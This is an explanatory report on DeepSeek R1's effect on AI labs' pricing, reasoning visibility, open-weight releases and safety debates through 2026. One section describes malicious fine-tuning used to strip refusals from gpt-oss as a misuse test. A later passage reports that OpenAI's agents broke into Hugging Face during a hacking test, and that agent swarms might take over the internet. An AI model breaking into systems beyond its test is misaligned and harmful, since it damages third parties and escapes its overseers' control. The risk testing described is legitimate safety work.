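R1 users saw the text the model produced while working on a problem, while o3-mini users saw an edited version of its reasoning. The edited version is easier to read, but it is less useful to someone looking for the exact step where the model went wrong, or to a competitor looking for training data, because the editing may have removed failed attempts.

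Noam Brown of OpenAI called the new summaries "a big step closer" to the raw chain of thought. He wrote that when he showed people o1-preview before its release in 2024, seeing the chain of thought live was usually the "aha" moment for them, so OpenAI knew that visible reasoning impressed people but chose to hide it.

R1 probably changed that decision by making secrecy a bigger disadvantage and less useful. Users could now compare ChatGPT with a popular free chatbot that showed its full reasoning, and a lab that wanted examples of written reasoning could get them from R1 with DeepSeek's permission. OpenAI still held back the raw text, so it evidently thought some secrecy was worth keeping.

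The press also linked the update to R1. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*, wrote that it came "in the wake of" R1, and Tangermann, citing Bloomberg, wrote that OpenAI would "mimic" R1. Altman's remark is evidence of the link beyond the timing.

### Sorting out R1's influence

The evidence that the other changes were responses to DeepSeek is weaker. Microsoft explained its unlimited free access by saying that many people had been "hitting limits", and did not mention DeepSeek. A journalist made the connection in January, in Laptop Mag's *"Truly magical" ChatGPT feature comes to Microsoft Copilot*, which told readers to "Forget DeepSeek". Tangermann called free access to o3-mini "another apparent attempt to compete with DeepSeek", but OpenAI did not say so in its announcement.

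Some of the changes clearly built on work or plans that predated R1. Google had released Flash Thinking in December and already offered it free to developers, so adding it to the Gemini app was a small further step. OpenAI had planned to launch o3-mini around the end of January before R1 came out. But this doesn't prove that either company had planned to give everyone access before R1.

Microsoft's timing is ambiguous for the same reason. TestingCatalog's *Copilot Think Deeper opens to free users* (2025) reported that some free users had the feature by 24 January, three days before the market fell, so Microsoft wasn't reacting to the panic. But this was also four days after R1's release, in the same week that Nadella was praising the model at Davos. Microsoft already had a working paid feature and could have opened it to a few more people that quickly, at three messages a day, but it could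 just as well have scheduled the test weeks earlier.

Altman's promise of o3-mini to free users is the hardest to tell whether R1 prompted. He announced it on 23 January as "big news" and said that Plus subscribers would get "tons" of use too. R1 had been out for three days, and DeepSeek's app had not yet reached the top of the App Store. If Altman had decided before R1's release on 20 January, the promise had nothing to do with R1. An earlier decision is plausible because OpenAI had built o3-mini to be cheap to run.

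Two things suggest that R1 still played a part. Altman later told Stratechery that DeepSeek had changed his thinking about what to put in the free tier, although he didn't say he meant this particular promise. Three days were also enough time to make the promise, because OpenAI never told free users how many messages they would get and could set the limit as low as its computing power required. R1 therefore probably influenced the decision, or at least hurried the announcement. The fall in share prices and DeepSeek's week at the top of the App Store can't have done either.

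### Prices that stayed high

R1 did not start a general price war, since OpenAI's next big models were not cheap. On 27 February, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model that did not reason before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* page lists it at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. A million of each cost $225, 82 times as much as with R1. Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, called it "very expensive" and noted that its input price was 500 times that of OpenAI's cheapest model.

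Here too, the price per token exaggerates the difference. GPT-4.5's tokens cost two and a half to five times as much as o1's, but it wrote no hidden reasoning, so the 500-token answer in the earlier example would have cost 15 cents, compared with 25.5 cents from o1. GPT-4.5 could therefore be cheaper for short answers.

On 19 March, OpenAI set an even higher price for o1-pro, a version of o1 that uses more computing power for each question. It charged $150 per million input tokens and $600 per million output tokens, ten times the price of o1 (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI platform*).

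In April, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 in July. *OpenAI replaces GPT-4.5 with GPT-4.1 family plus o3 and o4-mini* described GPT-4.1 as its cost-effective equivalent, at $2 for input and $8 for output. The combined price was $10, compared with $225 for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 was a preview that was expensive to run, which is enough to explain its withdrawal without any influence from DeepSeek.

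Anthropic kept its Sonnet price the same after R1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens in December 2024, according to Willison. Dataku's *GPT-4.5 is the most expensive model ever released. Is it worth it?* lists the same prices for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month after R1. A million tokens of each type cost $18 in total, more than six times R1's price. Customers did get a better model for the same price, and it could reason at length, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not. But Anthropic evidently did not believe it had to come near DeepSeek's price to keep its customers.

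These cases suggest that R1 put pressure mainly on the prices of models with similar abilities. OpenAI sold o3-mini cheaply because developers could get similar results elsewhere for less. It could still charge a high price for a model it thought had no close substitute, at least until it had a cheaper substitute of its own.

### Free reasoning and DeepSeek's prices in late 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users unlimited text chats with GPT-5.6 Luna and a "Think" button for harder questions (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). Eighteen months earlier, Altman had promised them unlimited access to GPT-5. Luna was the smallest model in a later family, and free users had a single reasoning mode (Engadget, *ChatGPT*, 2026). Separate limits still applied to images and uploaded files.

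OpenAI replaced that model in October with GPT-6 Luna and gave most subscribers the larger GPT-6 Sol. Its strongest reasoning option, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, stayed in the more expensive plans. People paid for ChatGPT in January 2025 partly to get any reasoning, but by late 2026 they were paying for larger models and more control over how long those models think.

Doubleword, which runs other companies' models and sets its own prices, charges more for a newer DeepSeek model than DeepSeek charged for R1 at launch. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* page lists the August 2026 version of V4 Pro at $1.32 per million input tokens and $3.96 per million output tokens. A million of each costs $5.28, nearly twice R1's launch price and about what o3-mini cost in January 2025. DeepSeek itself may charge less. Doubleword's customers pay half as much if they can wait up to 24 hours.

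OpenAI's reasoning models have become much cheaper over the same period. It now lists o3, the successor to o1, at $2 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for o1. Doubleword's input price for V4 Pro is only about a third lower than o3's, though o3 is now an old model. The gap depends on the model and the month, because OpenAI's newer models come in several sizes and sometimes at temporary prices. For example, OpenAI guaranteed a promotional price for GPT-5.6 Sol only until 21 November 2026. o1 was 27 times as expensive as R1. For an OpenAI model to be 27 times as expensive as V4 Pro at Doubleword, it would have to cost about $145 for a million input tokens plus a million output tokens.

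## Open weights: from Altman's admission to OpenAI's own release

In the Reddit session where Altman credited R1 with changing his mind about visible reasoning, another user asked whether OpenAI would release model weights. Altman replied that the company was discussing it (quoted in full in Willison, 2025). "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here," he wrote, and he thought OpenAI needed "a different open source strategy". He also said that not everyone at OpenAI shared this view and that it was "not our current highest priority".

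People often repeat the remark without those qualifications. Fortune ran a news agency report that included them, but its headline left them out and linked the remark to the "DeepSeek shock". Altman didn't mention DeepSeek in that answer. He discussed it in reply to a different question, conceding that OpenAI would have less of a lead. R1 very probably prompted the admission, given how much attention DeepSeek was getting that week, but Altman was giving a personal opinion, not announcing a policy.

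### Amodei's view

Amodei thought open weights mattered much less. He told ChinaTalk that his essay on export controls would have been almost the same if DeepSeek had kept R1's weights private and sold access through an API. To him, the important news was that a Chinese company had made a strong model. He estimated that a competing model's strength had accounted for "about 80 to 90%" of how much it mattered to Anthropic, and called the availability of weights mostly "a red herring".

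Amodei's reasons were mainly commercial. Whether or not a model's weights are open, someone has to run it on a cloud and charges a margin. The cost of running models also varies widely and changes fast. In some weeks, Anthropic improved its efficiency by about 20%. Amodei therefore expected companies to compete on model quality and on how cheaply they could run their models. He had seen no evidence that customers preferred a model because its weights were open, apart from "a little bit of a convenience factor". He also predicted that companies that start with open weights often stop once they need to make a profit.

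The hosting argument does not account for who earns the margin. Suppose generating a million tokens costs $1 and the only company with the weights charges $3. A 20% efficiency gain saves that company 20 cents. If it publishes the weights, other hosts can sell the same model, and competition may push the price close to $1. The customer then saves almost $2, and the developer loses most of its profit. DeepSeek accepted that risk when it released R1.

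Amodei's evidence about customers also came mostly from Anthropic's own market. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so a company that needed to run a model on its own machines would have looked elsewhere.

### OpenAI's plan and its motives

Altman announced on 31 March 2025 that OpenAI would release an open-weight reasoning model "in the coming months", according to The Star's *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* (2025). OpenAI had last released the weights of a language model in 2019, with GPT-2.

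OpenAI said it was responding to demand. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, wrote in a post quoted by Willison that start-ups and developers wanted to fine-tune models for specialized tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data.

Goldman (2025) heard similar reasons from people in the industry for the Fortune article *Why OpenAI caved to open-source on the same day*. Naveen Rao of the data company Databricks gave the examples of a financial company that didn't want customer data to leave its own systems and a manufacturer that wanted AI in factory equipment with no internet connection. Neither could use ChatGPT or OpenAI's API. Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester Research, pointed out that an open model would also help OpenAI sell its other services, because OpenAI could then handle a whole project for such customers.

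Rao also saw rivalry with Meta, since Llama had made Meta the West's leading name in open models. Altman encouraged that reading on X by promising that OpenAI would not do anything "silly" like barring services with more than 700 million monthly users, a reference to a restriction in Llama's licence.

OpenAI had previously said that it did not release open models partly because Chinese companies might exploit its technology. Lehane, who had warned the White House about DeepSeek two weeks earlier, now cited competition with China as a reason to release one. He wrote on LinkedIn that American AI needed "a balance between open and closed models" to prevail over China's. Rao told Goldman that OpenAI was "talking out of both sides".

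Altman was more direct about China after the release. He told CNBC in August that competition from Chinese open models had been one of the factors in the decision. He said that without an American alternative, the world would have built mostly on Chinese models.

Rao doubted that the planned model was a big reaction to DeepSeek, but R1 probably gave OpenAI more reason to meet an existing demand. Banks and manufacturers had reasons to run their own models long before R1, and OpenAI had managed without their business. After R1, those companies could download a reasoning model close to o1 in performance from DeepSeek, so OpenAI had more to lose by ignoring them.

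### Two delays

Altman first planned to release the model in June, but that month he postponed it until "later this summer." He said OpenAI's researchers had come up with something unexpected, and did not mention safety (Tech.co, *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'*, 2025).

On 11 July, with about a week to go, Altman postponed the launch again. He wrote that OpenAI needed time to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", and explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025). Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote that "This one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Deprecating a model means retiring it, as OpenAI was doing with GPT-4.5 that month. If somebody found a dangerous flaw in an open model, OpenAI could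 publish a corrected version but could not make anyone switch to it.

The explanation fits what Altman said in March. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is planning on launching its first open-weight model in years* (2025) quoted his promise to test the model under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for judging dangerous abilities, and to do "extra work" because people would modify the model. Outsiders can't tell whether safety was the only reason for the second delay.

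### What OpenAI released

OpenAI released two models on 5 August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) gives their sizes, shown here next to R1's.

| | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 21 billion | 117 billion | 671 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 3.6 billion | 5.1 billion | 37 billion |
| Memory needed | 16 GB | 80 GB | About 671 GB |
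| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | MIT |
| Comparable OpenAI model, according to the developer | o3-mini | o4-mini | o1 |

Both are mixture-of-experts models that handle only text. The larger one has 128 experts in each layer and uses four for each token. OpenAI stored most of the parameters in about half a byte each, so the larger model's 117 billion parameters take up roughly 60 gigabytes and fit on one high-end chip. The smaller model can run on a good laptop.

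The Apache 2.0 licence for gpt-oss, like R1's licence, allows almost any commercial use. Unlike OpenAI's API terms, it also lets competitors distil the models. Users can read the models' full chain of thought, because OpenAI could not hide it once the models ran on other people's machines. OpenAI said it had not trained the reasoning to look acceptable, and advised developers not to show it directly to their users.

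OpenAI's open release fell well short of its best work. Fortune (2025) noted that the company was keeping its training data and the methods behind its most advanced models secret. Two days after the release, OpenAI launched GPT-5 without releasing the weights. Rao had predicted in April that OpenAI would choose a big model, but not one so big that it would compete with the models the company sold.

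Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, ranked gpt-oss-120b as the best American open-weight model in comments that Willison reposted. It placed the model behind o4-mini and two Chinese models: the May 2025 update of R1 and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. R1 used seven times as many parameters per token, so OpenAI's model was impressive for its size. But Altman had wanted an American alternative to Chinese models, and developers who wanted the strongest open model still had to choose a Chinese one.

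### The tests for misuse

Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to stop refusing dangerous requests, as an attacker might. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues call this "malicious fine-tuning" (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). For biology, they used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats, and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which players break into a test system to find hidden text. They then compared these versions with other open and closed models.

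OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes tests of whether an attacker could bring the larger model up to "High" capability, a threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach that threshold even when altered with OpenAI's own training tools. The altered models did worse than o3, which was also below the threshold.

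The other question was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most of the tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that gpt-oss might marginally increase open models' biological abilities.

The answer to the question about attackers is fairly convincing, because few attackers could match OpenAI's tools and expertise, and three outside groups reviewed the method. But it applies only to the techniques of August 2025, and people with better techniques can still download the same weights years later.

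Comparing a model with other open models is a weaker safeguard because the test becomes easier to pass whenever another lab releases a stronger open model. DeepSeek and other Chinese labs had therefore made gpt-oss easier to justify, and gpt-oss could do the same for the next model. Many such releases could greatly increase the danger even if each added only a little.

OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss was closer to Amodei's position on security than Altman's remark on Reddit suggests. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he didn't want a very powerful model to reach China through theft or open release, but that a weaker one was "not concerning either way". OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding it was not powerful enough to be very dangerous.

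### Meta's turn away from open weights, and back

Meta, by contrast, moved away from open weights. Zuckerberg told investors in January 2025 that DeepSeek had strengthened his belief in open models, but after Llama 4 disappointed, Meta kept the weights of its next main model private.

| Date | Model | Release |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Open weights, Llama licence |
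| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed, sold through Meta's first paid API |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open weights, Meta's own licence with commercial limits |

*Life After Llama* described Muse Spark as a pivot from the open-weights strategy, and *Meta Sparks A Price War* said Meta now presented itself as a cheap alternative to its rivals instead of an open one. As Amodei had predicted, Meta had begun to charge for its models after years of giving them away, having spent heavily on a new AI team.

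But the fully closed period lasted only about four months. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reported that Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and runs on a computer with one consumer graphics card. Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote that "Meta's open-weights line is back" and noted that every earlier open release from Meta had a more restrictive licence.

Zuckerberg published a long essay the same day. He warned against a few companies, governments or institutions controlling advanced AI, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). He also defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", which put him at odds with OpenAI and Anthropic. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that he also wanted lower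 barriers for American open models so they could compete with Chinese ones.

Muse Spark Open was much larger. It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion for each token, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). It fits on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, each with 512 gigabytes of memory. Meta said the licence would let "many developers" use it free, which implies that others have to pay or ask permission.

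The claim in Meta's title was open to dispute from the day it appeared, when Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the same distinction to a new Nvidia model. Artificial Analysis may not have tested Meta's model by then.

### The strongest open models in late 2026

Chinese companies still make most of the best open models. The ranking in Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, the Chinese edition of its comparison of open-weight models, had these at the top in mid-November 2026:

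| Model | Developer | Score | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 46 | 2.8 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | 33 | 552 billion |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI, China | 32 | 753 billion |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines, United States | 31 | 594 billion |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi, China | 30 | 1 trillion |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | InclusionAI, China | 30 | 560 billion |
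| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 26 | 1.1 trillion |

The ranking listed no model from Meta or OpenAI, so it doesn't show whether Muse Spark Open was the best American one. Kimi has a large lead over the other open models. When Moonshot launched it in October, it ranked fourth on the index among open and closed models, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

OpenAI does not seem to have released a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss. It listed no open-weight language model among its releases from July to early November 2026. In August, it was still using the year-old gpt-oss-120b to demonstrate the speed of its new chip in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*. Users had been asking for a newer model since at least the spring, in the forum thread *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*.

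Developers' choices in 2026 give Amodei's argument mixed support. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use that July on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models. The ranking counts tokens, which favours cheap models, and it misses customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Still, it suggests that many developers don't need the strongest model. They may have chosen these models for price rather than openness, but open weights help keep prices low because several hosts can compete.

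Amodei's point about hosting has become stronger as open models have grown. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro would take up about 2,800 gigabytes, four times as much as R1, so very few customers could run it themselves.

At least one company has used a model specifically because its weights were open. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself, BNN Bloomberg reported, because closed models had restrictions on cybersecurity work.

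## What lab leaders and staff said about safety and racing

On 27 January 2025, Altman promised to bring some releases forward but did not mention safety testing. Two days later, Mowshowitz wrote in his round-up *DeepSeek* that Altman had handled R1 "with grace", but paraphrased the promise as "I'll go faster and take less precautions".

Altman's silence is some evidence for this reading. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes time, and a company in a hurry can cut it short without its customers noticing. The Financial Times reported in April that OpenAI was giving testers days instead of months with some new models, but that report doesn't show what Altman intended in January.

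Mowshowitz assumed that OpenAI would save time by testing less, but a company can also save time by moving staff from other projects or releasing a model it has already finished and tested. In December, OpenAI had invited outside safety researchers to test o3 and o3-mini. It then launched o3-mini on schedule and o3 late. Mowshowitz gave no evidence about OpenAI's testing, so his remark is better read as a warning about incentives than as an account of what the company did.

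Two OpenAI employees raised concerns that week about DeepSeek's safety precautions. Stephen McAleer asked whether DeepSeek had any safety researchers. He said that if it kept scaling up reasoning models, it should adopt a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, as OpenAI and Anthropic had. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, thought a better question was whether Chinese science fiction prepared people to think about such risks, and he took comfort from the novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Mowshowitz was not reassured, because he read the book as endorsing paranoia and an endless war of all against all.

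Another user told McAleer that DeepSeek had signed a safety commitment organised by CAICT, an institute backed by the Chinese government. Signatories promise to test their models and to research the loss of human control over AI, but the commitment isn't legally binding. Mowshowitz called it the first positive sign from DeepSeek on safety, "however small".

Mowshowitz was more worried about the US government. David Sacks had said R1 showed that Trump was right to rescind President Biden's executive order on AI, which Sacks said had "hamstrung" American companies. Mowshowitz feared that the government would go further and press the labs to drop safety work to beat China.

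### Steven Adler's resignation

On the same Monday as Altman's post, Steven Adler announced that he had left OpenAI, where he had led safety research. He called a race to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work) "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". He wrote that no lab had solved alignment, the problem of keeping AI working towards human goals, and that racing made it less likely that anyone would solve it in time.

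*Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) set these remarks beside the news about DeepSeek, but the passages it quoted do not mention the company. BGR's *ChatGPT Safety Researcher Quits, Says He's 'Pretty Terrified'* reported that Adler had quit in mid-November, two months before R1 came out, so R1 can't have caused his resignation. R1 may have affected when he announced it, but there is no evidence that it did.

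Adler's argument still describes the labs' position that week well. He wrote that they were stuck in "a really bad equilibrium". Even if one lab wants to be responsible, "others can still cut corners to catch up, maybe disastrously", and this pushes everyone to speed up. On that view, believing that a competitor would otherwise overtake him was enough reason for Altman to release models faster, even if he cared about safety as much as before. Adler hoped the labs would be candid about the regulation needed to stop the race.

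### Amodei's argument for a buffer

Amodei worried about the same race but proposed a different way out. He set it out in his interview with ChinaTalk in early February. He had long held the view, he said, but this was "the first time I'm talking about it". The argument has five steps:

1. If the United States and China are neck and neck, both will keep pushing ahead, because AI has so much economic and military value.
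2. American safety laws run into the same problem. Opponents say that China will jump ahead if the United States slows down, and Amodei called this argument "absolutely correct".
3. A lead solves the problem. A country that is two years ahead could spend perhaps six months making its own systems safe and still be in front.
4. A country can gain a lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Speeding up leaves less time to be careful.
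5. Export controls hold China back, so they widen the lead without requiring American labs to go faster.

He did not think American companies needed a similar lead over one another, because one law could bind them all. He saw "Hobbesian international anarchy" between the United States and China, with no authority above them to enforce a deal. He thought treaties might make things 10% safer, and that the two countries should pursue that improvement. In his view, only truly convincing evidence that AI endangered civilisation might persuade them to do more, and he told people who wanted a pause that producing it was their "number one task".

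By his estimate, V3 was only 7 to 10 months behind comparable American models, and R1 had followed o1 even faster. A six-month delay would have used up most or all of that lead, which also explains why he considered the controls of January 2025 too weak.

Amodei acknowledged that staying ahead of China was "in tension" with being careful. He expected the United States to need "some amount of acceleration" as well as export controls, and said the whole plan might be futile.

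The plan's main weakness is that nothing obliges a country with a lead to use that lead for safety. The table gives invented values for the United States' options if China goes as fast as it can.

| Position of the United States | Value of racing | Value of slowing down for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Level with China | 1 | 0 |
| Two years ahead, mainly worried about accidents | 1 | 2 |
| Two years ahead, mainly eager for a longer lead | 3 | 2 |

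When the United States and China are level, slowing down is the worse choice. A two-year lead raises the value of slowing down from 0 to 2, as Amodei argued. But the lead may also make racing more attractive, in which case the United States will keep racing. Export controls can make caution feasible without ensuring that a government or company chooses it.

In his January essay, Amodei himself suggested that the United States might make a temporary lead last by using its AI to build better AI, which would mean using the two years to go faster. American policy also leaned toward speed. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a strategy of slowing China down while promoting American companies' pursuit of AGI.

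The lead over China also didn't help one American lab slow down while its American competitors kept going. A company two years ahead of DeepSeek but three months ahead of Google would fall behind Google if it spent six months on safety work. Amodei's answer was a law that applied to all American labs. His plan therefore needed both export controls and safety legislation, but in early 2025 the government had shown far more interest in the controls.

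### Anthropic's bioweapons test

Amodei also told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had run its national security tests on DeepSeek's models. The tests check whether a model will produce information about bioweapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model did "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" and had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against generating this information.

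Amodei added that he did not think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", though he thought they might be later that year or the next. News reports that quote only his first remark make the result sound more urgent than he did.

He did not say which DeepSeek model Anthropic had tested, how many questions it asked, how it worded them or how other models scored, so nobody can repeat the test from his description. The version matters because the same model can behave differently depending on where it runs. Mowshowitz pointed out that DeepSeek's website censored political questions that R1 answered well when people ran it on their own machines.

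The result also mixes up whether a model will answer with whether its answer would help an attacker. A model that answers every question with weak material may be less dangerous than one that refuses nine times out of ten and gives expert help the tenth time. "No blocks" describes only whether the model answered, and Amodei's caveat suggests he thought the help itself was still limited.

DeepSeek had rewarded R1 for harmlessness in its last round of training. If Anthropic tested R1, that training evidently did not extend to these questions. On 29 January, Fortune reported in a headline that researchers warned DeepSeek could be "tricked" into giving bomb instructions. The need for a trick suggests that at least the version those researchers used probably had some safeguards. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September, DeepSeek rated the model's safety on its own as moderate, about level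 with GPT-4o, and higher with the filter DeepSeek runs on its service.

Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, which is a reason to want the details behind the finding, but the finding is plausible. Even good refusals would have offered limited protection, and the knowledge in an open-weight model matters more, because people with enough skill can train the refusals out, as OpenAI later did in its tests of gpt-oss.

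Amodei advised DeepSeek to take seriously the risks of misuse and of AI acting on its own. He said he would be happy for the company to copy Anthropic's safety methods, though his first hope was that its engineers would come to work in the United States.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

Altman had promised faster releases, but eighteen months later he was talking about slower ones. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare.

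That month, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories said, much as Adler had, that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". By September, it had 1,386 signatories. Mowshowitz named Amodei and several of Anthropic's co-founders among the signatories in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

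OpenAI's researchers also began to sound more cautious. In January 2025, Mark Chen had promised to push compute "aggressively" into both pretraining and reasoning. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a later statement by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Leo Gao, also at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

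Some staff did not believe their employers would slow down. Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because he thought Anthropic was more cautious, then left the industry in September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. He accused both of "gambling with our lives", which is close to the word Adler had used for the race.

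A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his own call for AI companies to improve their models' abilities more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI was advancing "drastically faster" because it had begun to help build its successors. The other was that the Hugging Face attack showed what badly aligned agents might do once they became more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

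The other leaders responded within a day or so. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis said the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). In early 2025, all three had responded to R1 by saying their own models were better or soon would be.

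Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees, so that others can trust its commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

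The second and third steps follow from what he had told ChinaTalk, that one law could bind all the Western companies and that only strong evidence of danger might bring China to an agreement. He had also expected to learn a lot about the danger over "the next year, year and a half", and the attack on Hugging Face came 17 months later.

In January 2025 he emphasized AI that builds better AI as a way for the United States to keep its lead, but by September 2026 he was emphasizing caution, writing that labs should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

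He also argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This may be why in early 2025 he wanted a lead that labs could later use to work on safety, and didn't ask them to slow down immediately.

### Whether the labs would slow down

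Leaders gave up little by calling for a slower pace, but Anthropic went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators and had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is less than a quarter of the six months he had spoken of in 2025. He still called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", and acknowledged that a leading company speeds up the whole field even if it sets a good example.

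Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed the warning about commercial pressure but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, so limits on everyone's speed could help it stay ahead. People had raised a similar suspicion about Amodei's support for export controls. Karpf also asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Amodei's November essay partly addresses this concern, because he proposed legislation requiring risk assessments and outside testing.

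Anthropic had said that slowing down alone would not achieve much either, because a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing (quoted in Downes, 2026, a commentary also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The labs had kept racing in January 2025 for the same reason.

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI", and he wanted to keep export controls. Anthropic had restated the case for them in May. According to a summary by gu-log (2026), the company believed closing loopholes and deterring distillation could give democracies a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. But Bloomberg Intelligence's figures put Chinese models only 6% behind on test scores in June. If those scores are a fair guide, the labs' leaders were calling for a slower pace before the United States had the buffer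 Amodei had thought it would need.

A larger lead might also make an agreement harder to reach. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asked how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wanted. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argued that China would never accept a deal that left it permanently in second place. Salib wanted the United States to threaten to restrict trade, so that China would prefer a mutual slowdown. On that view, export controls are useful for bargaining, but the United States would have to be willing to give up part of its lead in return. Amodei had told ChinaTalk that the eventual plan should be to negotiate "from a position of strength". By November 2026, the two governments had taken a first step towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.
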